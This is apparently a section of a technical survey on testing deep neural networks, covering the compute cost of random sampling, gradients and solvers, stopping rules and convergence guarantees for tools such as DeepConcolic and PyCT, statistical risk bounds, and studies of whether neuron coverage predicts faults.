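The Lipschitz experiment has a similar gap. Random testing could use up to two million network runs per image. One round of DeepConcolic's compass search on a digit takes up to 1,568 runs, two for each pixel, so the search stays under two million if it needs fewer than about 1,275 rounds. Sun and colleagues show that the search finds larger ratios, but they report neither the number of rounds nor the time, so their results don't establish that it takes less computation.

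### Random sampling against a solver

The three-neuron example network is small enough for an exact comparison. The aim is to switch on the third neuron within an L-infinity distance of 0.4 of the seed (0.2, 0.6), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The permitted inputs form a rectangle with $x_1$ from 0 to 0.6 and $x_2$ from 0.2 to 1, which has an area of 0.48. Within it, the third neuron is on only where $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5$, a triangle in the corner with sides of 0.1 and an area of 0.005. The chance of hitting it with a uniformly random input is

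$$p = \frac{0.005}{0.48} = \frac{1}{96}$$

Random sampling therefore needs 96 draws on average, with about a 4% chance of needing more than 300. The solver needs two linear programs, one to switch on the second neuron and one to switch on the third. Sampling is faster if a linear program takes longer than 48 network runs, as it almost certainly does on a network this small.

If the radius is reduced to 0.36, the triangle's sides shrink to 0.02 and the average number of draws rises to 2,016. The same two linear programs still find an input, because their solution is 0.35 from the seed. Below a radius of 0.35, no permitted input switches the neuron on, and random sampling would continue until the tester stopped it.

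The number of inputs matters even more. Suppose that a first-layer neuron gives all $n$ pixels weights of the same size, and that it switches on once its sum rises by a fraction $f$ of the largest rise the ball allows. If every pixel changes by a random amount within the ball, the chance of success is approximately

$$p \approx \Phi\big(-f\sqrt{3n}\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

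| Pixels or colour values | Rise needed, as a share of the maximum | Average random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 24 |
| 784 | 5% | 130 |
| 784 | 10% | 1.6 million |
| 784 | 20% | more than $10^{21}$ |
| 3,072 | 10% | more than $10^{21}$ |

On the digit network that runs in 0.07 milliseconds, 130 draws take about a hundredth of a second and 1.6 million take about two minutes. A linear program would take around half a second in either case. If a solver call takes 0.9 seconds, drawing inputs and calling the solver take the same time on average on this network when each draw has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of success.

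However, the table supports using gradients more strongly than using solvers. A single gradient step, which takes about as much compute as three network runs, would succeed in all five rows. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron's gradient is zero at the seed because both earlier neurons are off. A tester can instead follow the second neuron's gradient and then the third's, reaching (0.55, 0.95) in seven steps of 0.05. This takes roughly 21 runs, compared with 96 random draws.

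A solver is worth the computation when many conditions must hold at once. Sign-sign coverage, for example, requires one neuron in a layer of 78 to change sign while the other 77 keep theirs. A gradient step that changes that neuron's sign may also change several others, whereas a linear program includes all 78 conditions as constraints.

### Spreading the cost over many inputs

Batching is the simplest way to reduce the time each input takes. A graphics processor can run hundreds of small images in little more time than one, so DeepHunter mutates a whole batch and runs the mutants together. The coverage record stays the same until the batch finishes, so several mutants that exercise the same new behaviour may all count as new. Large batches therefore suit searches in which few mutants exercise anything new, because such duplicates are then rare.

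Batching does little to speed up linear programs, but a tester can solve the linear programs for different seeds on different processor cores. The total computation stays the same, and two cores may spend time on requirements that a single new test would have met.

Reusing a change that has already worked also reduces the computation per test. Clover applies a change learned on one image to similar images. GUAP, a tool that Berthier and colleagues distribute with DeepConcolic, searches for one universal perturbation that fools a classifier on a whole set of images. After that search, each further test requires only adding the perturbation to an image and running the network once. But because the tests all contain the same change, thousands of failures may reveal a single weakness, and GUAP does not direct the change towards uncovered neurons.

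A learned generator also moves the cost to the start. Training it takes a fixed time $F$, after which each input costs $c'$ instead of $c$. It pays off after

$$M > \frac{F}{c - c'}$$

inputs. If training takes an hour and replaces linear programs of 90 seconds each, that is about 40 inputs, while against random mutations of 0.1 milliseconds it is 36 million. The tester gives up precision, because a generator tends to produce the kinds of change it learned in training and doesn't guarantee that an input meets a given requirement or stays within the radius. The tester also has to train it again when the network changes.

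For large networks, Sun and colleagues replaced the linear program in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* with a gradient search. The search starts from a labelled image $x_1$ and a perturbed copy $x_2$. It moves $x_2$ back towards $x_1$ if too many other neurons have changed and further away otherwise, adjusting the step size each time. It reached more than 90% sign-sign coverage on a CIFAR-10 network. They also ran it on VGG16, an ImageNet network far too large for their linear programs, using 2,000 random pairs of neuron groups instead of single neurons. Between 10.5% and 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial, depending on group size.

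This search follows the gradient of the network's output rather than that of the target neurons, so it finds a suitable input only if one lies along that path. When it fails, the tester learns even less than from a linear program with no solution, which rules out one activation pattern. Using groups of neurons also makes the criterion coarser.

Monitoring fewer layers, as in the tutorial's first-layer run, reduces both the bookkeeping and the size of the linear programs. But the clothing network's first layer contains 80% of its hidden neurons, so covering that layer completely would look like good coverage of the whole network. Each of those neurons responds only to a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, and the tests may exercise very little of how the later layers process their outputs.

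These differences in compute suggest starting with random mutation, then using gradients for the neurons that remain uncovered, and saving the solver for requirements that neither method can meet. Berthier and colleagues say their ultimate goal for DeepConcolic is to combine fuzzing with symbolic search, but the 2021 version doesn't do this. A tester can approximate the combination by running the methods one after another and using the saved tests from each as seeds for the next, as long as every distance check still uses the original labelled images.

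## When to stop, and why the search has no convergence guarantee

A tester who runs random mutation, gradients and a solver one after another still has to decide when to stop. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme doesn't specify how much fuzzing is enough, and the company told Böhme that the decision depends mostly on the individual researcher's experience. A proof that the search converges would give the tester a firmer basis for that decision, but "convergence" can mean several things.

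### Four meanings of convergence

| Meaning | Concolic testing | Coverage-guided fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| The program halts | Yes, because it gives up at a cost or time limit | Only when the tester's time limit ends the run |
| Coverage reaches the highest attainable value | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| The search finds every failure in the input model | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| An estimated failure rate approaches the true rate | It makes no such estimate | No guarantee, because feedback changes which inputs it draws |

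Reaching the highest attainable coverage does not imply finding the failures. The three-neuron network from the concolic sections shows why:

$$u_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad u_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2) - 0.5$$

Suppose the seed is (0.2, 0.6), the L-infinity radius is 0.3, and the label changes when $u_3$ rises above −0.2. The tests (0.4, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7) switch on the first two neurons. No valid input switches on the third, so coverage cannot rise further. Both tests keep the seed's label, but the valid input (0.5, 0.9), where $u_3$ is −0.1, changes it.

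Listing every failure is also unrealistic, because pixel values are continuous and failures usually fill whole regions. A more useful goal is a method that returns a failure whenever one exists. Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds a failure or proves that none exists.

The share of a tool's tests that fail also does not measure how often the network fails. On handwritten digits, 13.93% of DeepConcolic's tests failed, but a solver had placed those inputs at chosen boundaries. Running the tool for longer would not bring this figure closer to the share of the ball that the network misclassifies.

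### Deciding whether a requirement is possible

Sun and colleagues note that the time needed to check whether an existing test suite meets a requirement grows polynomially with the size of the suite. They also state, without proof, that deciding whether any suite could meet the requirement is NP-complete.

Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$", all of which must be true at once. Give the network one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Let $L_j(x)$ add up the terms of clause $j$, where a negated variable contributes $1 - x_i$. Then build a neuron with the sum

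$$u = -\sum_i \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\big) \;-\; \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - L_j(x)\big)$$

The bracket for each variable is zero if $x_i$ is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. The last term is zero for every true clause and positive for every false one. The sum $u$ therefore never exceeds zero, and it equals zero only for an assignment that makes the whole formula true. Since DeepConcolic counts a neuron with a sum of zero as on, some input switches on this neuron exactly when the formula has a solution. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is the standard NP-complete problem. Deciding whether any input switches on a neuron is no harder, because a correctly guessed activation pattern can be checked with one linear program.

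NP-completeness means that no known method is fast on every network, but a method can still be guaranteed to finish. A tool could solve one linear program for each activation pattern of the earlier neurons and eventually reach a definite answer. In the small network, the third neuron has only four such patterns. The table gives the highest value of $u_3$ within 0.3 of the seed for each pattern.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Highest $u_3$ | Where |
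|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −0.5 | everywhere |
| on | off | −0.3 | (0.5, 0.3) |
| off | on | −0.1 | (0.5, 0.9) |
| on | on | −0.5 | (0.5, 0.5), the only such input |

All four values are negative, so the requirement is impossible to meet. The same enumeration for one second-layer neuron in a network with 78 first-layer neurons could require solving $2^{78}$ linear programs, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$.

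### Impossible or merely not found

DeepConcolic doesn't enumerate patterns, so it cannot prove that the third neuron is out of reach. From the test (0.3, 0.7), its linear program returns (0.55, 0.95), which the validity check rejects because it is 0.35 from the seed. The suite hasn't changed, so the published algorithm could rank the same test first, solve the same program and reject the same input repeatedly until it reaches its computation limit. An implementation that remembers failed attempts would waste less time but would still put the requirement on the failure list.

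Sun and colleagues write that the algorithm stops when it has satisfied all requirements or when no further requirement can be satisfied. But the algorithm treats the second condition as met once every remaining requirement is on the failure list, which only means that the tool stopped trying to satisfy them. A reported coverage of 67% can therefore be the maximum, as it is with a radius of 0.3, or it can mean that the tool missed a neuron it could have switched on, as it would with a radius of 0.36.

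PyCT, the concolic tester built on an SMT solver, has a similar problem. According to Hong and colleagues, its search ends when it finds a changed label, empties its queue of formulas, or runs out of time or memory. An empty queue would prove that no permitted input changes the label if the formulas describe the network exactly and include the comparisons that determine the label, and if the solver gives a definite answer for every formula.

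In practice these conditions fail. On Transformers the formulas treat the attention weights as constants, which is inexact. The published algorithm also moves on to the next formula whenever the solver returns no solution, so it treats a timeout as if the formula had no solution. The queue also rarely empties. Hong and colleagues ran 600 searches on their two-layer Transformer, 100 for each of six settings of the queue order, with one free coordinate and a limit of 1,800 seconds per image. PyCT changed the label in 331 searches, and the other 269 timed out.

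### How a fuzzer stalls

A fuzzer can get stuck because it discards inputs that would have led to new coverage after further mutation. Suppose it starts from the seed (0.2, 0.6) with a radius of 0.4, changes each coordinate by at most 0.15 per mutation, and keeps only mutants that switch on a new neuron. About one in 18 mutants of the seed switches on the second neuron, and the fuzzer keeps the first of these.

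The coordinates of that mutant add up to at most 1.1. Another mutation can raise the total to 1.4, but the third neuron needs 1.5 while the first is off. A mutant with a total of 1.3 would be a useful starting point for further mutation, but the fuzzer discards it because it activates no new neuron. Only one exact combination of moves would activate the first neuron, and random mutation has no realistic chance of producing it. Coverage stays at one neuron out of three however long the fuzzer runs, although valid inputs exist for all three.

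A finer criterion or larger mutations could keep the stepping stone. The search could also occasionally draw an input uniformly from the whole ball. If a share $p > 0$ of the ball satisfies a requirement, these draws will eventually meet it with probability 1. This guarantees convergence, but the expected wait is $1/p$ draws, which was more than $10^{21}$ for some of the neurons in the cost comparison above.

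A flat coverage curve therefore has at least two explanations, and the curve alone is not enough to tell them apart. Coverage can also start rising again after a long pause, as feature coverage did in Berthier and colleagues' runs.

Curves of the number of failures found are no more reliable. Hong and colleagues explicitly decline to treat the plateau in differential evolution's success count as evidence that the remaining inputs are robust. Their data support this, since PyCT changed the label in 236 of the 425 cases where differential evolution had failed.

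### What compass search guarantees

Sun and colleagues do claim that compass search, which DeepConcolic uses for Lipschitz coverage, has guaranteed first-order global convergence.

The phrase promises less than it seems to. Kolda, Lewis and Torczon (2003), in *Optimization by Direct Search*, explain that "global" means from any starting point. It does not mean that the search finds the global optimum. "First-order" means that the search approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Their proof for compass search rests on a bound that holds whenever no step improves the objective:

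$$\|\nabla f(x_k)\| \le \sqrt{n}\, M\, \Delta_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of coordinates, $\Delta_k$ is the current step length, and $M$ is a bound on how fast the gradient can change. As the step length shrinks to zero, the gradient at these points has to shrink with it.

A ReLU network has no finite $M$, because its gradient jumps wherever a neuron switches. Kolda and colleagues warn that compass search may then stop at a point that isn't stationary, especially if the kinks have a regular structure, as they do in a ReLU network. Three hidden neurons are enough to show this:

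$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

The search starts at the seed (0, 0.2), where $y$ is −0.2, and looks within 0.3 of it for the input whose output differs most from the seed's. With steps of 0.1, it moves to (0.1, 0.2) and then to (0.2, 0.2), where $y$ is 0.4 and the difference is 0.6. From there, any change to a single coordinate, however small, reduces the difference, so the search stops, even though raising both coordinates together to (0.3, 0.3) would give a difference of 0.8.

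Direct-search methods for non-smooth functions exist. *Revisiting Theoretical Guarantees of Direct-Search Methods* (Dzahini, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2024) describes how their convergence analyses rely on search directions that become dense, meaning that the search eventually tries directions arbitrarily close to any given one. This is demanding for an image with 784 pixels, and it still leads only to a generalised kind of stationary point. So if DeepConcolic fails to refute a Lipschitz constant, that does not prove the constant holds.

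### Estimating the chance of something new

Without a guarantee, a tester can still estimate how much another hour of testing would add. Böhme treats this as a version of a problem in ecology, where researchers catch a limited number of animals and estimate how many species they have missed. Each test input corresponds to an animal, and the behaviour it triggers corresponds to the animal's species.

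Suppose that a tester draws $n$ inputs independently from the same distribution and records one behaviour for each, such as the activation pattern of the last hidden layer. If behaviour $i$ has probability $p_i$, the chance of seeing it exactly once is $n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Write $f_1$ for the number of behaviours seen exactly once. Adding up these chances and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

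The right-hand side is the probability that one test shows a behaviour that $n-1$ other tests have missed. The observed count therefore gives an estimate of the chance that the next test shows something new. This is the Good-Turing estimate:

$$\hat{U}(n) = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Say that 10,000 random inputs show 500 patterns, of which 40 appear once and 16 appear twice. The estimated chance of a new pattern is 40/10,000, or one in 250 tests. Böhme also gives a formula for the number of behaviours still missing, which uses the number seen exactly twice, $f_2$:

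$$\hat{f}_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2} = \frac{1600}{32} = 50$$

The tester has then seen 500 of an estimated 550 patterns, or about 91%. His extrapolation formulas predict about 28 more patterns from another 10,000 tests, after which the chance that the next test reveals a new one would be about 0.18%. Lowering that chance to 0.01% would take roughly 46,000 tests beyond the original 10,000, which the tester can compare with the time available.

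The estimate depends on what counts as a behaviour. If nearly every input has its own activation pattern, $f_1$ is close to $n$ and the estimate stays near 100%. If the record distinguishes only a few common behaviours, the tester soon sees each of them many times, and the estimate falls to zero whatever else the network does. If the record tracks neuron coverage, one input switches on many neurons at once, so $f_1/n$ instead estimates the average number of newly covered neurons per test.

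When no error has appeared, Böhme calls the chance of discovering something new the residual risk. He reasons that an input that exposes an error would count as a new species, so the chance of an error cannot exceed the chance of discovering something new. This bound holds for the true probabilities, but the estimate can be lower than the true chance of an error. If the tester records only "pass" or "fail" and all 10,000 tests pass, $f_1$ is zero and so is the estimated risk, although rare failures may exist.

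### When feedback changes the sampling

The derivation assumes that every test comes from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption by design, because each input it keeps changes which inputs it generates next. If it has made 10,000 mutants of one seed and ten behaviours have appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next mutant shows something new is 0.1%. If it then moves to a seed where one mutant in 50 shows something new, the true chance is 2%, or 20 times the estimate. The estimate can also be too high, when the fuzzer moves from a productive seed to an exhausted one.

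*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) tested the estimates on AFL, using six ordinary programs and 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The bias was reasonably low and shrank as the number of inputs grew. AFL's inputs and behaviours differ a lot from those of a network fuzzer, so a tester would have to repeat the check on the network fuzzer, by making a prediction halfway through a run and comparing it with what the second half finds.

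Even an unbiased estimate describes only what this fuzzer would find. In the stalled example, the same two behaviours keep recurring, so $f_1$ falls to zero. The estimate is then correct, because the fuzzer will discover nothing more, but two of the three neurons are still uncovered.

*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, Olivas and colleagues, 2025) lists later work on ordinary programs that builds on these ideas. One line of work quantifies the risk of stopping a fuzzer early. Another estimates how many paths are reachable, so that the tester can stop when the number of covered paths nears that estimate.

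### Extrapolating the worst case

Baez and colleagues themselves want to predict how much larger the maximum found by their fuzzer would get if it kept running. The fuzzer compares two runs of a Java program that differ only in a secret input, and looks for the largest difference in the number of instructions executed. A large difference could let an attacker infer the secret from the running time.

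They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values. The method keeps only the observations above a high threshold and fits a curve to the amounts $t$ by which they exceed it:

$$H(t) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi\, t}{\hat{\sigma}}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

$H(t)$ is the share of these excesses that are at most $t$, and $\hat{\sigma}$ sets their scale. The shape parameter $\xi$ matters most. If $\xi$ is negative, the values have a finite maximum that the method can estimate. If it is positive, the probability of large values falls so slowly that Baez and colleagues consider a guarantee infeasible.

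Their introductory example is a password check from a Java security library. After 3,226 runs, the fuzzer had found a maximum difference of 69 instructions, and 13 observations exceeded the threshold. For the next 20,000 runs, the fitted model predicted a maximum of 73.3, with an interval from 47.7 to 98.9. The observed maximum was 96, near the top of the interval. Predictions for shorter horizons were worse. For the next 1,000 runs, the interval was 36.3 to 50.3, but the observed maximum was 84. The observed maximum exceeded the interval at four of the five horizons they list.

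On larger Java libraries they report no underestimates, but the predictions were 32.8% to 206.8% too high. A tester could apply the same method to a network by recording the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right one. On a norm ball this difference has a finite maximum because the network's output is continuous. But the method also assumes independent observations, and the values from random inputs may give no sign of a narrow region of adversarial examples.

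### Random sampling with a confidence bound

Plain random sampling gives up feedback and gains a guarantee in return. If a share $p$ of the inputs fails, the chance that $n$ independent draws all pass is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still compatible with 3,000 passes at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.000998$$

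If 3,000 draws produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The calculation uses no information about the network, so it works just as well for a network with billions of parameters.

The bound applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from. If the tester drew uniformly from an L-infinity ball, it bounds the share of that ball that fails, but not the failure rate on real photographs, in the ball around another seed, or on inputs an attacker has chosen. It also covers only failures that the oracle detects, which Böhme points out is true of all such statistics.

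The tester must fix the number of draws in advance. If a tester finds a failure after 2,000 draws, discards the run and keeps restarting until 3,000 draws in a row pass, the resulting bound is not valid. Testing many seeds also requires more draws per seed, because one bound in 20 may be wrong. For the bounds on 100 seeds to all hold at once with 95% confidence, each seed needs about 7,600 draws without a failure.

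Mangal, Nori and Orso argue in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that, because training is itself random, a network is unlikely to behave correctly on every input, so it may be reasonable to call it robust if it fails only on very unlikely inputs. This standard is sensible for random noise but poor where someone has a reason to look for the unlikely inputs.

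They also point out that rare failures take a prohibitive number of samples. On the small digit network that runs in 0.07 milliseconds, showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes 3 million samples, or three and a half minutes. Showing that it is below one in $10^{12}$ takes almost seven years. Mangal and colleagues propose using symbolic analysis to avoid redundant samples, but their short paper doesn't test this hypothesis.

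Böhme suggests borrowing from rare-event analysis. One technique, splitting, estimates the failure rate in stages. The tester finds the tenth of the inputs with the smallest margin between the scores of the right label and the highest-scoring wrong one, samples further among inputs with margins at least that small, and repeats. Because each stage keeps one input in ten, six stages reach a rate of one in a million, with thousands of draws per stage instead of millions in total. The result is an estimate, and the method can miss failures that are not surrounded by inputs with small margins.

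### Bounds that tighten and proofs

According to Böhme, Rushby argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because a physical system behaves continuously, whereas software may behave quite differently between two tested cases. A ReLU network is more like the bridge in this respect. If $c$ is a valid Lipschitz constant for the network, each test also limits how much the output can change near the tested input.

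In the three-neuron network, $u_3$ has a Lipschitz constant of 2 under the L-infinity norm. Divide the ball into boxes and run the network at the centre $z$ of each. If no point of the box is more than $r$ from the centre, then everywhere in the box

$$u_3(x) \le u_3(z) + 2r$$

With the whole ball as one box, the centre is (0.25, 0.6), where $u_3$ is −0.5, and $r$ is 0.3. The maximum of $u_3$ is therefore between −0.5 and 0.1, which does not settle whether the neuron can switch on. If the tester cuts the box into four smaller ones, $r$ falls to 0.15, and the highest value at the new centres is −0.375. The maximum now lies between −0.375 and −0.075, which is below zero, so five runs of the network are enough to prove that the requirement is impossible. These are called anytime bounds because the tester can stop at any time and still have a valid range.

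The method needs a proven constant, so it isn't enough that DeepConcolic's search found no counterexample to one. Multiplying together the largest amplification of each layer gives a safe value, which is 4 here instead of 2. With that looser constant, the same proof takes 85 runs. The number of inputs is a much bigger obstacle, because halving every side of a box with 784 dimensions produces $2^{784}$ boxes, or about $10^{236}$. Sun and colleagues therefore describe global optimisation as able to handle large networks but sensitive to how many input dimensions may change.

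Ruan and colleagues' L0 search gives similar bounds. If no grid value of any single pixel changes the label, changing the label on that grid requires altering at least two pixels. Ruling out all pairs raises the bound to three. With five values per pixel, checking the pairs takes about nine minutes on the 0.07-millisecond network, and checking the triples takes eight days.

A complete verifier usually starts by computing ranges instead of running tests. Within 0.3 of the seed, $x_1$ lies between 0 and 0.5 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.9, so $u_1$ is at most 0.2, $u_2$ is at most 0.4, and $u_3$ is at most 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1. This last bound is too high because it uses a low $x_2$ for the first neuron and a high $x_2$ for the second, so methods that stop here can raise false alarms.

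The verifier then splits on the first neuron, whose state is still uncertain. If the neuron is off, $u_3$ is at most 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. If it is on, $x_2$ cannot exceed $x_1$, so neither exceeds 0.5, $u_2$ is at most 0, and $u_3$ is at most −0.3. Together, the two cases prove that $u_3$ is always negative, which DeepConcolic could not prove.

The number of cases can double with every uncertain neuron, so the difficulty implied by NP-completeness remains. In 2018 Sun and colleagues described constraint-based verifiers as limited to hundreds of neurons. Researchers have since applied verification to Transformers, but Hong and colleagues write that these methods still mostly replace attention and softmax with simpler bounds, and that proofs about a whole network often require too much computation for modern architectures. A verifier that runs out of time also leaves the question open, but its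 results separate "proved impossible" from "unknown", which a list of failures does not.

### A stopping procedure

1. Before the search, fix the labelled inputs, the norm, the radius and the total computing time. Decide whether the aim is to find failures, to raise coverage or to bound a failure rate, because each has its own stopping rule.
2. Compute ranges for every neuron in every ball and remove the requirements that they prove impossible. A requirement is impossible only if no ball allows it. This takes little computation, and in the example it already excludes the third neuron at a radius of 0.2.
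3. Set aside some valid tests and note 100 requirements that they meet and the seeds do not. Run the search without these tests. If it meets only 60 of the 100, many of the other unmet requirements are probably possible too.
4. Record why each attempt fails: no solution for one activation pattern, an input too far from its seed, or a timeout. Keep these apart from the requirements that a proof has excluded.
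5. When an hour of searching adds less than the tester considers worthwhile, change the seeds, the mutation size or the search method before stopping. Stop if two such changes in a row add little, or when the time from step 1 runs out.
6. If the aim includes a failure rate, draw a fresh random sample of a size fixed in advance, without any feedback, and calculate the bound from that sample alone.
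7. Give the seeds that matter most to a complete verifier with a time limit, and report each result as a failure, a proof or unknown.

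## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

A neuron coverage of 92% is evidence about faults only if inputs that raise coverage are more likely to expose failures than the same number of inputs that do not. The idea that higher coverage helps find faults comes from ordinary software, where covering more statements raises the probability of finding problems in the code, according to *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025).

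A tester can use a fuzzer's log for a first check of whether mutants that raise coverage fail more often. Suppose 500 of 10,000 mutants raise coverage and 60 of those fail, while 950 of the other 9,500 fail. The failure rate is then 12% for mutants that raise coverage and 10% for the rest, which slightly favours coverage. But mutants that raise coverage may lie further from their seeds, so the tester should compare mutants at similar distances. If the gap disappears in that comparison, raising coverage did not make failure more likely at a given distance.

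Only a few published studies run the same search with and without coverage feedback, which is the most direct way to learn whether coverage helps a tester find failures. Most compare the coverage of test suites with more or fewer failures, or compare coverage with the network's robustness.

### Early studies on image classifiers

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, summarise four critical studies that appeared soon after the first tools. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, found no correlation between the number of misclassified natural inputs in a test set and the set's structural coverage. They argued that the criteria are too coarse for adversarial inputs, because an adversarial example can meet exactly the same requirements as the correctly classified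 inputs around it. They also argued that the criteria are too fine for natural mistakes, because a mistake may be one of thousands of inputs that each meet a new requirement.

Li and colleagues also saw no advantage in using coverage to generate adversarial examples. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) generated them without coverage, by moving every pixel one step in the direction that most increases the network's error.

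Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, made neuron coverage an objective of test generation and found fewer test inputs as a result. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, add that raising neuron coverage in that study could make inputs less natural and correlate negatively with fault detection.

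The other two studies compared coverage with network quality. *There Is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) examined 100 image classifiers, measuring robustness with the global Lipschitz constant and with CLEVER, a score that estimates how large a change the network can withstand. Neither high coverage nor robustness implied the other. The coverage criteria did correlate with each other, so high figures for several of them provide less independent evidence than they seem to. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) likewise found that higher coverage does not necessarily mean a better model.

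Comparisons between networks are only indirect evidence of whether higher coverage finds more faults. A fragile network and a robust one can both reach 90% coverage, and a tester learns little from this about whether covering the last 10% of either would reveal failures. The results from Li and from Harel-Canada are more direct evidence, and both count against coverage.

Reaching 100% neuron coverage is no reason to stop testing either. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports corner-case behaviour that turned up after coverage was complete.

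### Suites of equal size

Usman and colleagues compared only test suites of equal size, which removed one source of error. They measured 14 settings of six coverage criteria on handwritten digits, in three experiments. The first used their sets of 800 images with one to ten digit classes. The second replaced up to 10% of 1,000 clean images with adversarial ones. The third instead replaced clean images with ones carrying a backdoor trigger, a white square in the corner that made a deliberately poisoned network classify the image as a 7.

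| Change to the suite | Settings in which coverage rose | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| From one digit class to ten | 11 of 14 | 97.0%, 96.6% |
| From no adversarial images to 10% | 10 of 14 | 98.2%, 88.5% |
| From no backdoor images to 10% | 5 of 14 | 98.5%, 89.6% |

Coverage did better than accuracy at distinguishing suites with few classes from suites with many. It did worst on the backdoor, where none of the neuron coverage or sign-based settings detected the change and four settings gave slightly lower coverage with the backdoor images than without them.

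These counts show only the direction of each change. Usman and colleagues divided every difference by the largest difference for that setting, so a rise from 30.0% to 30.1% looks the same as a rise from 30% to 60%. The adversarial experiment also had no control with random noise. FGSM could change each pixel by up to 0.30, and images with that much noise might raise coverage whether or not the network misclassified them.

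### Errors compared with noise in language models

Ren and colleagues included this control in their study of language models. They list six Transformers (BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, LLaMA and T5) and give detailed results for BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). These cover the three standard designs, with an encoder, a decoder or both. The tasks were translation, summarisation and four kinds of text classification.

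They measured seven criteria: neuron coverage with three thresholds, k-multisection coverage with three section counts, and boundary coverage, its upper-only variant, NLC, NLC+ and causality-aware coverage with one setting each. This makes 11 settings, or 33 configurations across three models.

The experiment on errors started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. The researchers then added either 5,000 adversarial versions, whose edits changed the label, or 5,000 noisy versions, whose similar edits did not. For example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" in a question left the label unchanged, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed it.

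Adding noisy texts raised boundary coverage almost as much as adding adversarial texts, so the increase is weak evidence that the criteria detect errors. Averaged over the encoder models, noisy texts raised coverage by 19.3 percentage points and adversarial texts by 19.8. For BERT, adversarial texts raised it from 49.6% to between 65.7% and 70.4%, depending on the attack.

Ren and colleagues give the extra coverage from adversarial texts over all configurations as 0.32% in their abstract and 0.28% in their results, but the values in their table average 0.23 percentage points. All three figures are below a third of a point, and by the table's values, noise alone produces about 95% of the total rise in coverage.

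The remaining difference is probably not all due to chance. In paired tests over five runs, adversarial texts raised coverage significantly more than noise for all three designs under four settings: neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75, k-multisection coverage with 100 sections, upper-only boundary coverage and causality-aware coverage. However, the attacks keep editing a text until its label changes, so the adversarial texts may contain more edits than the noisy ones, which could explain part of this small difference.

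A rise in coverage is very weak evidence that a test suite exposes more failures. If boundary coverage rose by 20 points, a tester could not tell from that figure whether the new inputs caused 5,000 errors or none.

### What coverage says about diversity

The case for coverage is stronger for comparing how varied two test suites are. Pei and colleagues recommended neuron coverage partly because, unlike code coverage, it depends on the inputs. The 10,000 standard test digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in their three digit-recognition networks, so the measure could at least distinguish a narrow suite from a broad one.

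Ren and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they compared 5,000 real texts with two sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them, one of 5,000 texts and one larger. A criterion passed if its coverage was highest for the real texts and lowest for the smaller altered set. On the classification tasks, 26 of 33 configurations passed. The second test compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage should rise in that order, and it did in 30 of 33 configurations.

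In both rankings, the sets differ in size as well as diversity, and a larger set made in the same way nearly always covers at least as much. Comparisons between equal-sized sets are more informative, and they support coverage even more strongly. The real texts had higher coverage than the 5,000 altered ones in 30 of 33 configurations, and the other three were ties at 99% or above. Texts from two classes had higher coverage than texts from one in 31 configurations, if a printed 0.11 is read as 0.011, and the other two were ties close to 100%.

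But it is not obvious which suite is more diverse. The ranking of real texts above altered ones follows an experiment on images by Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), who introduced NLC in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. Kim and colleagues dispute this ranking. They compared the spread of neuron activations in the CIFAR-10 test set with the spread in sets made by adding noise to 100 images. When they chose the 100 at random, the two distributions were almost identical. When all 100 came from one cluster of similar images, the difference was about 200 times as large. Noisy copies of a well-chosen sample can therefore produce activations nearly as diverse as those from the full set, even though a person would call the copies duplicates.

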